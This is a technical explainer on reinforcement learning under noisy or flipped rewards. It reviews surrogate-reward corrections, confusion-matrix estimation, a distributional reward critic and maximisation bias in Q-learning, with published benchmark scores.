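CartPole gives a reward of +1 at every step. If each reward is flipped to −1 with probability ω, the average observed reward per step is 1 − 2ω. This average is positive when ω is below 0.5, so longer episodes still bring more total reward. When ω is above 0.5, the average is negative, and the agent does best by dropping the pole as soon as possible. The table gives the published scores, out of 200, for agents trained for 10,000 steps. CEM, the cross-entropy method, tries out many policies and keeps those with the highest returns. SARSA is closely related to Q-learning, and dueling DQN is a variant of DQN with a different network.

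| ω | Reward used in training | Q-learning | CEM | SARSA | DQN | Dueling DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | observed | 170.0 | 98.1 | 165.2 | 187.2 | 187.8 |
| 0.1 | surrogate, C known | 165.8 | 108.9 | 173.6 | 200.0 | 181.4 |
| 0.1 | surrogate, C estimated | 181.9 | 99.3 | 171.5 | 200.0 | 185.6 |
| 0.3 | observed | 134.9 | 28.8 | 144.4 | 173.4 | 168.6 |
| 0.3 | surrogate, C known | 149.3 | 85.9 | 152.4 | 175.3 | 198.7 |
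| 0.3 | surrogate, C estimated | 161.1 | 82.2 | 159.6 | 186.7 | 200.0 |
| 0.7 | observed | 56.6 | 19.2 | 12.6 | 17.2 | 11.8 |
| 0.7 | surrogate, C known | 177.6 | 87.1 | 151.4 | 185.8 | 195.2 |
| 0.7 | surrogate, C estimated | 172.1 | 83.0 | 174.4 | 189.3 | 191.3 |

Without correction, DQN's score drops from 187 to 173 as ω rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and to 17 at 0.7. A policy that moves the cart at random keeps the pole up for about 20 steps, so at ω = 0.7 DQN, dueling DQN and SARSA have learned to drop the pole rather than simply failed to learn.

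The threshold is one half because the false reward is −1. If the noise had turned +1 into 0 instead, the average reward per step would have been 1 − ω, which is positive for any ω below 1, so longer episodes would always have earned a higher total reward on average.

Below the threshold, the correction helps CEM most, tripling its score at ω = 0.3. Part of the reason may be the constant that the correction adds to each reward. Since no true reward is -1, Wang and colleagues set e₋ to 0. At ω = 0.3, the correction then turns an observed +1 into 1.86 and leaves -1 unchanged. Over a 100-step episode, the observed return averages 40 with a standard deviation of 9, while the surrogate return averages 100 with a standard deviation of 13. This makes differences in episode length easier to distinguish from the noise, which matters for CEM because it ranks policies by their returns.

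Averaging the observed rewards cannot replace the correction when noise is high. Wang and colleagues also trained agents on a running average of 100 observed rewards, as a simple alternative to the reward estimator. At ω = 0.3, DQN scored 183 with the average and 187 with estimated surrogate rewards. At ω = 0.7, it scored 16 with the average, because the observed rewards still averaged -0.4. Averaging the surrogate rewards raised the score from 189 to 196.

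On Pendulum, Wang and colleagues sorted the continuous rewards into 17 intervals and flipped rewards from one interval to another. Under rand-one noise, DDPG scored -1.03 at a noise weight (ω) of 0.1, -1.23 at 0.3 and -8.76 at 0.7. With a known confusion matrix, it still scored -1.09 at 0.7. At this weight, rand-one noise changes most rewards in a given interval to the same wrong value, so it can reverse the agent's preferences much as the flips in CartPole do.

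### PPO on Atari games

For Atari, Wang and colleagues trained PPO for 50 million steps on most games. Their published table lists five of them.

| ω | Reward used in training | Alien | Carnival | Phoenix | Ms. Pac-Man | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | observed | 1,835 | 1,239 | 4,609 | 1,709 | 849 |
| 0.1 | surrogate, C known | 1,737 | 3,967 | 7,586 | 2,547 | 1,611 |
| 0.1 | surrogate, C estimated | 2,844 | 5,515 | 5,669 | 2,295 | 2,334 |
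| 0.3 | observed | 538 | 920 | 2,600 | 1,110 | 409 |
| 0.3 | surrogate, C known | 1,669 | 4,220 | 4,172 | 1,470 | 728 |
| 0.3 | surrogate, C estimated | 1,543 | 4,094 | 2,589 | 1,591 | 262 |
| 0.7 | observed | 495 | 380 | 127 | 492 | 0 |
| 0.7 | surrogate, C known | 1,806 | 4,089 | 4,970 | 1,448 | 493 |
| 0.7 | surrogate, C estimated | 1,618 | 4,529 | 2,792 | 1,917 | 329 |

The table has no row for PPO trained on the true reward, and Wang and colleagues plot learning curves for that case only in Pong. The scores therefore show how much the correction helped, but not how much the noise had lowered performance. Without the correction, PPO lost between 26% and 71% of its score when ω rose from 0.1 to 0.3. At ω = 0.7, the average reward is 0.7 for a step that scores no points and only 0.3 for a step that does. At that noise level PPO scored exactly 0 in Seaquest, where the random policy of Romoff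 and colleagues scored 68, so PPO had apparently learned to avoid points.

Wang and colleagues report overall gains of 84.6% at ω = 0.1 and 80.8% at ω = 0.3 with an estimated matrix. These percentages compare the summed scores of the five games, so games with large scores count for more. The same calculation on the listed scores gives 82% at ω = 0.1. Carnival alone accounts for half of the gain at ω = 0.1 and 70% at ω = 0.3. At ω = 0.3, the estimated matrix made no difference in Phoenix and lowered the score in Seaquest.

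The estimated matrix also led to higher scores than the true one in three of the five games at ω = 0.1. Wang and colleagues suggest that leftover noise may help the agent explore, but each score averages only three runs, so the differences could be due to chance.

### When most steps pay nothing

Flips do the most damage in games where points are rare. Suppose that the true reward is 1 on 2% of steps and 0 on the rest, and that 10% of all rewards flip. Of 1,000 steps, 20 earn a point, and the agent observes 18 of those points. It also observes 98 false points on the other 980 steps. Only 18 of the 116 observed points, about 16%, are real. With 30% flips, the share falls below 5%.

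The false points also add a constant 0.1 per step, which makes up most of the 0.116 the agent observes on average. Carnival, a shooting gallery, ends when the player runs out of bullets, so under such noise the agent can collect more reward by not shooting. This may be why the correction helped so much in that game.

Surrogate rewards remove the constant by replacing an observed 1 with 1.125 and an observed 0 with -0.125, so the reward averages 0 on an empty step and 1 on a scoring step. But a false point still receives the same 1.125 as a real one. The surrogate reward on an empty step therefore has a standard deviation of 0.375, which with γ = 0.99 accumulates to a standard deviation of about 2.7 in the discounted return. By comparison, an agent that scores on 2% of steps has a true discounted return of only 2.

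Romoff and colleagues found that Gaussian noise of about this size reduced A2C's score in Seaquest to 163. PPO scored 1,611 in the same game at ω = 0.1 with a known confusion matrix. But PPO trained for five times as many steps, and Romoff and colleagues' average includes the early part of training, so the two scores do not show which kind of noise is easier to tolerate.

Wang, Guo and colleagues proposed a way to shrink the constant without knowing the flip rates. Their "peer reward" is the observed reward minus another observed reward, drawn at random from a different step. In the example above, the random reward averages 0.116 if it comes from the agent's own play. The peer reward then averages -0.016 on an empty step and 0.784 on a scoring one. The difference is still 0.8, but the constant is almost gone. Subtracting a random reward adds variance. The method requires e₊ + e₋ to be below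 1, because it can't reverse a negative factor.

### Estimating the matrix by majority vote

An agent outside an experiment would rarely know C. Wang and colleagues estimate it during training in four steps.

1. The agent stores the rewards it has observed for each combination of state and action.
2. For each combination, it takes the most frequent observed value as the true reward.
3. Among all combinations with the same presumed true reward, it counts how often each value appeared. These shares fill one row of the matrix.
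4. It inverts the estimated matrix, computes surrogate rewards and repeats the process as new observations arrive.

With two possible reward values and a flip rate of 0.3, the vote is wrong for 16% of combinations after five observations each, but for less than 2% after 25. The method requires the true reward to be fixed for each combination. If an action's true reward were 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest, the agent would see the same rewards as if the true reward were always 1 and 30% of rewards were flipped.

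The agent can estimate flip rates that change over time, provided that it discards old observations. In a small test task, Wang and colleagues changed the rates three times within 70,000 steps, and the estimates tracked the changes.

The vote needs repeated visits to the same state, so Wang and colleagues divided the states of CartPole into 80 cells and those of Pendulum into 16,000. For Atari they treated 32 neighbouring frames as a single state and kept the latest 1,000 of these. This grouping is crude for games where points are rare. If one frame in 32 earns a point, the vote assigns all 32 a true reward of 0 and counts the point as a flip. The confusion matrix's row for a true reward of 1 then gets almost no data.

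With two reward values, such errors may do little harm. In the example with 2% true points and 10% flips, the vote would estimate e₋ at 0.116 instead of 0.1. If the empty row keeps its starting value of no flips, an observed reward of 1 stays 1 and an observed 0 becomes -0.13. The true matrix gives nearly the same values, 1.125 and -0.125. This would explain why estimated matrices did about as well as known ones at ω = 0.1. Wang, Guo and colleagues still criticise the vote as inefficient in large state spaces and warn that errors in C can accumulate during training.

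### Flip rates above one half

At ω = 0.7 the vote should fail. In CartPole, 70% of the observed rewards in every state are -1, so the vote gives -1 as the true reward and 30% as the rate of flips to +1. The surrogate rewards computed from this matrix average -1 per step, so the agent should learn to drop the pole. But in the published results, DQN scores 189 with the estimated matrix, and the plotted estimates follow the true flip rate even at 0.9.

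A true reward of +1 with a flip rate of 0.7 and a true reward of -1 with a flip rate of 0.3 produce the same distribution of observed rewards, so no method can distinguish them from the observed rewards alone. Distinguishing them requires further knowledge. For example, an experimenter who knows that every true reward in CartPole is +1 could estimate the flip rate by counting the -1s.

The published procedure contains no such step. The example commands in the released code, *RL with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020), have the user enter the true flip rate, even for runs with an estimated matrix. The program needs this rate to create the noise, so the commands do not show whether the estimator also uses it.

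The same puzzle arises in Atari. At ω = 0.7, most of the observed rewards on empty frames are 1, so the vote should yield 1 as the true reward and the agent should keep avoiding points. Yet PPO scored 4,529 in Carnival with the estimated matrix and 4,089 with the true one. The published table has no Pendulum scores with an estimated matrix at ω = 0.7. The scores with a known matrix are good evidence that surrogate rewards work beyond the threshold, but those with an estimated matrix are not evidence that a vote can find the flip rates there.

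Later papers state the missing condition. Wang, Guo and colleagues assume that e₊ + e₋ is below 1, and Chen and colleagues assume that the true reward is the one the agent observes most often.

### The distributional reward critic

The surrogate reward depends only on the observed reward, not on the state or action, although these could reveal whether an observed reward is plausible. The reward estimator does use them, but it predicts the average observed reward, which is misleading when flips shift the average. Chen and colleagues combined the two ideas in their distributional reward critic, a network that predicts how likely each reward value is in a given situation and takes the most likely value as the true one.

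The method handles continuous rewards by dividing the range of possible rewards into bins of equal width. The noise moves a reward to another bin but keeps its position within the bin. With five bins of width 2 between 0 and 10, a reward of 3.1 lies in the second bin. If the noise moves it to the fifth, the agent observes 9.1.

1. The network receives the state, the action and the next state, and outputs a probability for each bin.
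2. It trains to predict the bin of the observed reward.
3. The method picks the most probable bin and shifts the observed reward there by a whole number of bin widths. If the network picks the second bin for the observed 9.1, the corrected reward is 3.1.
4. The agent, PPO in the MuJoCo experiments, trains on the corrected rewards.

If the network picks the right bin, it recovers the true reward exactly, because the shift reverses the noise. Chen and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible network recovers the true reward as the amount of data approaches infinity, provided it uses the right bins and the true bin is the most frequent one.

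The usual loss for such a network is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed bin. This loss treats all wrong bins alike. Chen and colleagues multiply it by

1 + |ŷ − ỹ| / (n − 1),

where ŷ is the number of the predicted bin, ỹ that of the observed bin and n the number of bins. An observation at the opposite end of the range from the prediction therefore counts double. They call the result ordinal cross-entropy.

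The extra weight helps the network predict rare rewards. Early in training on HalfCheetah, almost all rewards fall into one low bin, and a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy tends to predict that bin every time. The agent then gets no extra reward when it first runs faster. Averaged over all noise settings, PPO scored 2,127 on HalfCheetah with ordinal cross-entropy and 852 with ordinary cross-entropy. In Hopper, where the episode ends when the robot falls and good rewards are less rare, the scores were 2,678 and 2,199.

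### Choosing the number of bins

If the critic's bins do not match those of the noise, shifting by whole bins no longer restores the true reward exactly. Many narrow bins reduce this error but leave the network with fewer observations per bin to learn from. Chen and colleagues therefore try to find the number of bins that the noise uses.

Their method relies on how the critic's loss changes with the number of bins. The loss rises until the critic has as many bins as the noise, and then levels off. Suppose the noise leaves a reward in its bin with probability 0.8 and moves it to each of two other bins with probability 0.1. The lowest cross-entropy loss a network can reach with these three bins is 0.64. If the critic merges the two wrong bins, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and the lowest loss is 0.50. Splitting the three bins further would not raise the lowest loss above 0.64, since each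 reward would still land in one of three places.

The general version of the method trains several critics in parallel, each with a different number of bins. After each round of training, it votes for the number of bins at which the loss seems to level off, and older votes count for less. The critic whose number of bins has the most votes supplies the rewards.

This version also estimates the reward range as the 1st to 99th percentile of rewards observed in the last 20 rounds. When it used all past rewards instead, the many low rewards from early training lowered the upper limit, and PPO's score on HalfCheetah without noise fell from 2,698 to 1,668.

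### Results in MuJoCo

Chen and colleagues tested four tasks with 6, 10 or 16 bins and with 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of rewards moved to another bin, for a total of 48 settings with 50 seeds each. The critic with known bins scored best or within 5% of the best in 44 settings, compared with 11 for the reward estimator, the best alternative. The general version also did so in 44 settings, but it was compared only with plain PPO and the reward estimator.

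The full scores are in the preprint *The Distributional Reward Critic Architecture for Perturbed-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2024). The table shows the scores for ten bins with half of the rewards moved.

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no noise | 2,123 | 2,621 | 2,222 | -4.9 |
| PPO | 2,188 | 948 | 1,464 | -42.4 |
| Reward estimator | 2,104 | 1,166 | 1,727 | -77.8 |
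| Surrogate reward, C known | 2,632 | 763 | 884 | -19.0 |
| Distributional critic, bins known | 2,687 | 2,279 | 2,238 | -5.4 |
| Distributional critic, bins estimated | 2,664 | 2,259 | 2,170 | -20.5 |

With known bins, the critic restores most of the clean score in all four tasks. Estimating the bins lowers the score only slightly, except in Reacher. A run took 30 minutes with either known bins or the reward estimator, and 34 minutes with estimated bins.

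The critic does worst with few bins and a lot of noise. With 70% of rewards moved, it scored -3 on HalfCheetah with six bins and 2,250 with sixteen. In the six-bin case, the true bin keeps 30% of the rewards and the other five share 70%. Chen and colleagues note that moved rewards spread less evenly when there are few bins, so a wrong bin may receive close to 30% or even more. If it receives more, the most frequent bin is no longer the true one.

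### Why the true matrix lost to plain PPO

In all 12 noise settings in Walker2d, PPO did worse with surrogate rewards from the true confusion matrix than with no correction. In HalfCheetah, it did worse in eight of 12. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. The surrogate reward does not use the state or action to remove noise, and the method's setting for rescaling rewards strongly affects the score and is hard to tune.

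The arithmetic of the correction supports the first explanation. Suppose that moved rewards land in each of the other bins equally often. With ten bins and half of the rewards moved, the differences between average observed rewards shrink to 44% of their true size. The inverse matrix multiplies both these differences and the noise by 2.25. It also removes a constant, which makes no difference in HalfCheetah. PPO therefore gains nothing from the correction there, while its critic has to fit larger numbers with the same signal-to-noise ratio.

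Rounding is another likely cause. Wang and colleagues' method replaces all the continuous rewards in a bin with the same value, so the agent gets no credit for improvements within a bin. The loss should then be greatest with few bins, even when there is little noise. With 10% of rewards moved in HalfCheetah, the true matrix gave scores of 1,645 with six bins, 2,196 with ten and 2,379 with sixteen. Plain PPO scored between 2,391 and 2,535 in the same settings. The distributional critic avoids this loss because it keeps each reward's position within its bin.

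In Walker2d, the constant may also have helped plain PPO. Chen and colleagues point out that the perturbed rewards in Hopper and Walker2d are positive on average, which encourages the robot to stay up. The surrogate reward removes this incentive. But PPO with the true matrix still did better than plain PPO in most of the Hopper settings, so the constant does not explain the whole pattern.

### CartPole and Pendulum with more seeds

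Chen and colleagues also repeated the CartPole test with DQN, using 50 seeds and a version of the task with episodes of up to 500 steps. The standard errors are mostly between 18 and 28.

| ω | DQN | Reward estimator | Surrogate, C estimated | Surrogate, C known | Distributional critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 394 | 372 | 340 | 264 | 455 |
| 0.2 | 313 | 436 | 364 | 382 | 455 |
| 0.3 | 278 | 385 | 324 | 352 | 435 |
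| 0.4 | 252 | 285 | 252 | 228 | 332 |

Surrogate rewards made DQN worse at ω = 0.1, better at 0.2 and 0.3, and no better at 0.4. So below the threshold, more runs did not reliably reproduce the gains that Wang and colleagues found for DQN. The reward estimator beat both forms of the surrogate reward at every ω, which makes sense because the average observed reward is still positive here and the agent benefits mainly from lower variance.

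On Pendulum, with 17 bins and 90% of rewards moved, DDPG scored -786 without correction and -1,192 when corrected with the true confusion matrix. If the moved rewards are spread evenly across the other bins, the inverse matrix multiplies differences between rewards by 23 at this noise level, and it amplifies errors too. The distributional critic scored -438. It can still work at this noise level because the true bin keeps 10% of the rewards, while each of the 16 others gets less than 6%.

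With only two reward values, if more than half of the rewards are flipped, the true value is no longer the most frequent. Chen and colleagues tested CartPole only up to ω = 0.4. At ω = 0.7, their critic would learn that -1 is the most likely reward in every state, and the agent would again learn to drop the pole.

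## How reward noise spreads through Q-learning targets

PPO and A2C, the agents in most of the experiments so far, learn the value of the policy they follow. Q-learning, the method behind DQN, instead learns from the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′). The maximum in this target turns part of the reward noise into an upward error, which does not cancel out the way random errors do.

### One noisy reward

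Suppose an agent passes through states A, B and C in every episode, and in one episode the reward it observes after C is too high by 1. The agent keeps its estimates in a table, and each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way to its target (a step size of 0.1). With γ = 0.99, the error spreads as follows.

1. The target for C is too high by 1, so the estimate for C rises by 0.1.
2. In the next episode, the target for B contains γ times the estimate for C, which makes it too high by 0.099. The estimate for B rises by about 0.01.
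3. The agent then revisits C and observes an accurate reward, which shrinks the error there to 0.09.
4. The error in B keeps growing and peaks at about 0.04 after nine or ten episodes. The error in A peaks at about 0.03 after some twenty.

The error gets smaller as it spreads back from C to B, but it lasts longer. Summed over all episodes, the errors in B come to 99% of those in C.

If C offers only one action, rewards that are too high and rewards that are too low have opposite effects on B and cancel on average. If C offers two equally good actions, the effects don't cancel, because B's target uses the higher of the two estimates. This asymmetry is called maximisation bias. A reward that is too high lifts one estimate above the other and raises B's target, while a reward that is too low pushes one estimate down but hardly changes the target, which then uses the other estimate.

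A2C and PPO don't take a maximum over action values, so the drops in performance that Romoff and colleagues found in Pong and HalfCheetah came from variance alone. In their MuJoCo runs, the reward estimator cut the variance of the bootstrapped targets by an average of 60% under Gaussian noise and 77% under random replacement.

### The size of the upward bias

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how large the bias can be. They assumed that the estimates for n equally good actions carry independent errors, spread evenly between −ε and ε. Each error is zero on average, but the largest of the n errors is not, and it makes the target too high by an average of

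γε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

The bias is γε/3 with two actions and 0.89γε with the 18 actions of the full Atari joystick. It is smaller if one action is clearly better than the rest, and it disappears when the error ranges of the best and second-best actions don't overlap.

The errors in this formula can have any source. To see what reward noise contributes, suppose every reward carries Gaussian noise with σ = 1 and the step size α stays at 0.1. Each update keeps a share 1 − α of the old error and adds α times the new noise. Once the variance v of the error has settled, it satisfies

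v = (1 − α)²v + α²σ², which gives v = ασ²/(2 − α) = 0.053.

The typical error in each estimate is the square root of this, about 0.23. The largest of four independent Gaussian errors averages 1.03 standard deviations, so the highest estimate among four equally good actions is too high by 0.236 on average.

If the same thing happens in every later state, the inflation builds up. A state's estimate inherits the inflation b of the next state plus a fresh 0.236, both discounted. Hence b = γ(b + 0.236), and

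b = 0.236γ/(1 − γ) ≈ 23.

This is a high estimate because it assumes four equally good actions in every state, independent errors and an episode that never ends. With 10 decisions left, the inflation is only 2.2, and with 100 left it is about 15. In a deep network, the estimates for different actions share most of their layers, so their errors tend to rise and fall together and taking the maximum inflates the target less. However, the calculation counts only the noise in r and ignores fluctuations in the estimates of later states, which makes the figure lower.

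With a noise level of σ = 0.3 from the Atari experiments and Pong's six actions, the same arithmetic gives an upper figure of 8.6, compared with a reward of 1 for winning a point.

*Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) confirms two parts of this account in a small task with Gaussian noise, where overestimation grew with σ and was worse when the actions had similar values. The paper's method gradually replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent takes, as in SARSA. With large σ, its estimates were still biased early in training but ended up close to SARSA's.

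A step size that shrinks over time removes the bias, but slowly. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, derived a lower limit for an agent that has tried each of k equally good actions N times and averages the Gaussian rewards it received. The bias one step earlier is at least about

0.68γσ√(ln k)/√N.

For four actions and σ = 1, that is 0.08 after 100 tries of each action and 0.008 after 10,000. According to *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021), if the starting estimates in a table are correct on average, later estimates are never too low on average.

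### When inflation changes the agent's choice

If every estimate is too high by the same amount, the best action still has the highest estimate. Döring and colleagues therefore attribute the harm to some actions' estimates being inflated more than others. This happens when one part of a task is noisier than another or offers more actions. Episode length can also cause it, because the inflation grows with the number of decisions left. In the example above, the inflation works like a bonus of about 0.24 for every further step, so it favours actions that prolong the episode, much as a positive constant does in Hopper.

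van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, demonstrated this with a simulated roulette player. The player could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all with an expected loss of about 5 cents, or walk away with nothing. After 100,000 updates of every action with γ = 0.95, Q-learning valued each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. The inflation was almost the same for all bets, but walking away ends the game, so its value stayed at 0 and the best action looked the worst. These runs used a step size of 1/n at the n-th update. A step size of 1/n^0.8, which forgets the early targets sooner, brought the values down to about $9.60.

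Thrun and Schwartz had found a similar failure without any randomness in the rewards. In their analysis, the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and nothing before. The true value then shrinks by a factor of γ with each step away from the goal, and the agent finds its way by moving towards higher values. Inflated value estimates can flatten or reverse this slope. By one of their bounds, an agent with five actions and a 60-step path needs errors below 0.0094, less than 1% of the goal reward.

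They tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. With their best method of approximating Q, learning failed completely at γ = 0.98, the highest discount factor they tried. With one type of neural network, the estimates were often too high by 10 or more, although no return could exceed 1. These errors came entirely from approximating Q.

Random errors can also change which action the agent chooses, even when the errors are unbiased. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) relates this to the action gap, the difference in true value between the best action and the next best. In the example with σ = 1, the difference between two estimates has a typical error of 0.32. The worse of two actions therefore has the higher estimate 38% of the time when the gap is 0.1, but only 6%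 of the time when it is 0.5.

The effect of overestimation on exploration is less clear. Van Hasselt notes that an agent tries overestimated actions more often, which gives it the data to correct them. *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* stresses the drawback that the agent spends its time on the actions with the largest bias. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, found that overestimation can help or hurt. In their test task, one action ends the episode with a reward of 0, and the other leads to eight actions with very noisy rewards. When the noisy rewards averaged 0.1, Q-learning found the best policy fastest, because overestimation led it toward the better choice. When they averaged -0.1, Q-learning was slower than the methods that reduce overestimation.

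### Stored rewards and frozen targets

On Atari, DQN typically trains on 32 stored steps after every four new ones, so it uses each observed reward, including its error, about eight times. Reusing a reward adds no information about the true reward. If the memory holds 25 observed rewards for an action, each with noise of standard deviation 1, the agent can at best learn their mean, which is typically off by 0.2. A small learning rate reduces the fluctuation around this mean but not the mean's own error, which stays in the targets until new samples replace the old ones. A larger memory helps because it holds more independent rewards.

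Prioritised replay, a common variant, trains more often on steps where the estimate is far from the target. A large error in a reward keeps the estimate far from the target, so the agent replays that step more often than steps with accurate rewards. *DisCor* (2020) compares plain SAC, SAC with prioritised replay, and a third method that does roughly the reverse of prioritised replay. An extra network predicts how much error has built up in the estimates behind each target, and the agent gives less weight to targets with a high predicted error. With Gaussian noise of σ = 1 on MuJoCo rewards, this agent learned somewhat faster than the other two and reached higher true returns. The paper shows these results only as curves, from four seeds.

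*SUNRISE* (2020) weights samples according to how much five SAC agents disagree about the next state's value. The more they disagree, the less a sample counts, down to half the normal weight. In the same kind of noise test, this weighting outperformed the unweighted ensemble, SAC and DisCor. With stronger noise on a simulated humanoid, random weights between 0.5 and 1 did worse than weights based on disagreement, so the gain did not come only from smaller updates. Because the weights depend on estimates of the next state's value and not on the reward r, the method limits the spread of old errors but does not detect a faulty reward when it arrives.

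Noise of σ = 1 is fairly mild for these agents. Without noise, SAC scored 4,474 on SUNRISE's version of HalfCheetah after 200,000 steps. If episodes last the usual 1,000 steps, that is about 4.5 per step, so the noise's standard deviation was about 0.22 times the average reward. Neither paper reports how far the noise shifted the value estimates, so the experiments don't show whether the weights reduced variance, bias or both.

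DQN also computes its targets with a frozen copy of the network, called the target network, which it renews about every 10,000 steps. Between renewals, training averages out some of the noise in r, but every target contains the copy's errors. The copy slows the inflation because each renewal carries it back by only one step. In the worked example, 100 renewals, or a million steps of play, would bring the inflation to about 15 instead of 23. SAC usually moves its target network 0.5% of the way to the current one after each update, which makes it a running average over roughly the last 200 updates. This smooths brief fluctuations but leaves the bias in place.

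### Multi-step returns

A multi-step target adds up n observed rewards before it turns to an estimate:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ max Q.

An n-step target contains more reward noise but takes the maximum only once every n steps. With n = 3 in the worked example, the noise in the target rises from 1 to 1.7 and the typical error of an estimate rises from 0.23 to 0.39, but the upper figure for the inflation falls from 23 to 13. In general, the variance from reward noise grows roughly in proportion to n, while the inflation shrinks roughly as 1/√n. Thrun and Schwartz recommended using more observed rewards to reduce the inflation, but the errors they studied did not come from the rewards, so the longer sum added no noise.

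Longer sums have another drawback in agents that learn from stored experience, because the stored actions may no longer be the ones the agent would choose. *DisCor* reports that, in Atari games without added reward noise, three-step targets raised its agent's score from 17 to 19 in Pong but lowered it from 175 to 47 in Breakout.

### Double Q-learning

Q-learning overestimates because the same errors determine both which action looks best and how good it looks. van Hasselt's remedy is to keep two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, and to train them on different samples. The target for Q₁ is

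r + γQ₂(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q₁(s′, a).

When lucky rewards inflate an action's value in Q₁, Q₂ still gives an independent estimate because it was not trained on those rewards. On average, this estimate is correct if all actions are equally good and too low otherwise. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and Q₁ ranks them wrongly 20% of the time. Even if Q₂'s values are accurate, the estimate then averages 0.8, although the best action is worth 1.

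van Hasselt tested the method in a small grid world where every step before the goal paid -12 or +10 at random. These rewards average -1 and have a standard deviation of 11. Over 10,000 experiments, double Q-learning earned much higher rewards than Q-learning, but after 10,000 steps its estimate for the starting state was hardly more accurate. It had errors of a similar size that did less damage to the order of the actions.

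Double DQN, from *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), applies part of this idea to deep agents by using the current network to choose the action and the target network to estimate its value. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) point out in *Deep Double Q-learning* that the target network is only an older copy of the current one, so the two share many errors and some overestimation remains. Their agent trains two sets of Q estimates on separately drawn samples and uses each set to supply the values for the other's targets. With five seeds per game, it beat Double DQN in 47 of 57 Atari games and overestimated less.

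These games had no added reward noise, which could make it harder to keep the two sets of estimates separate. Both sets learn from one shared memory, so a faulty reward can eventually reach both, whereas in van Hasselt's version each sample trains only one table. Nagarajan and colleagues also tried separate memories, which would keep a faulty reward out of one set, but they tested these without added noise too.

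### Averaging critics or taking the lowest

Averaged-DQN averages the value estimates from several recent copies of the network before it takes the maximum. If the errors of ten copies were independent, the bias of 0.24 per step would fall to about 0.07. Successive copies learn largely from the same stored rewards, so the actual reduction should be smaller. Lan and colleagues add that averaging a finite number of overestimates never removes the bias completely, because the average is still an overestimate.

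Taking the lowest of several estimates can remove the overestimation, but it can also cause underestimation. Lan and colleagues calculated the target's average error when an agent keeps N estimates for each action, takes the lowest for each, and picks the action whose lowest estimate is highest. They assumed equally good actions and independent errors between −τ and τ. The table gives the average error calculated from their formula, as a multiple of γτ.

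| Actions | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | -0.07 | -0.29 | -0.42 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.19 | -0.07 | -0.24 |
| 18 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

The best N therefore depends on the number of actions. The table holds τ fixed, but splitting the same data among the N estimates gives each one fewer samples and multiplies τ by √N.

Lan and colleagues then added reward noise to Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The true reward is -1 per step until the car reaches the top. They trained each method for 1,000 episodes, with 100 runs per setting, using the best of five step sizes. With little noise, all methods did about equally well. With a noise variance of 50 (a standard deviation of about 7, according to the appendix's figures), Q-learning and the averaging method failed to reach the top within 5,000 steps. Double Q-learning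 still had episodes of more than 400 steps late in training, and the lowest-estimate method was the most stable.

Inflation may explain the complete failures. For three equally good actions and the step sizes that Lan and colleagues tried, the formula above gives an inflation of 0.3 to 1.2 per step. Once inflation exceeds 1, it outweighs the penalty for each step, and driving around forever gets a higher estimated value than reaching the top. The agents in this test used a simple grid-like approximation of Q, not a deep network.

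TD3, a successor to DDPG, and SAC both use the lower of two critics' estimates. Neither agent takes a maximum over a list of actions, but the policy network moves towards actions the critics rate highly, including those they overrate, which creates a similar bias. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that both critics train on the same data, so a reward that is too high pushes both estimates up. If the two estimates have independent errors with standard deviation s, the lower one is on average 0.56s below the true value. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is only 0.25s below. Taking the lower estimate therefore guards better against errors that differ between the networks, such as those from their random starting weights, than against errors in the rewards they share.

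### Learning a distribution of returns

C51, which Bellemare, Dabney and Munos introduced in 2017, predicts the probability of each of 51 fixed return values instead of only the average return. It trains with cross-entropy, the loss that the distributional reward critic also builds on. In 2024, Farebrother and colleagues proposed training ordinary value estimates with this kind of classification loss.

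In tabular learning, predicting the distribution of returns instead of only their mean would not make the estimated mean less noisy. Each update mixes a share α of the target distribution into the old one, so the mean moves by α times its distance from the target's mean, as in Q-learning. The agent still picks the action with the highest estimated mean, so the maximisation bias remains.

Any protection must therefore come from the way the network trains. With a squared error, a target that is off by 10 produces a gradient ten times as large as one that is off by 1. With cross-entropy, the gradient for each of the network's 51 outputs is the difference between two probabilities, so it can't exceed 1 however extreme the target is. The fixed range of returns also limits inflation, since no estimate can rise above the highest value in the range. But the range must also be wide enough for the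 noise. With σ = 1 and γ = 0.99, reward noise alone gives the discounted returns a standard deviation of about 7. C51 moves any part of a target that falls outside the range to the nearest edge, which can shift the mean.

Döring and colleagues use the predicted distribution to decide where the agent needs protection. They prove that in a simple task with Gaussian rewards, the variance of the learned distribution equals the true reward variance on average. Their agent, ADDQ, keeps two sets of predictions and mixes the targets of Q-learning and double Q-learning. The double Q-learning target has a weight of 75% for actions whose predicted variance is more than a quarter above the average for that state, 25% for actions more than a quarter below it, and 50% otherwise.

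In a grid world with a region of low but highly random rewards, Q-learning overestimated the actions that led into the region, and ADDQ's estimates were much less biased. On ten Atari games without added noise, ADDQ was more stable than C51 and scored higher overall. On MuJoCo, it improved on SAC with a single distributional critic but performed much worse than the version that uses the lower of two critics' estimates.

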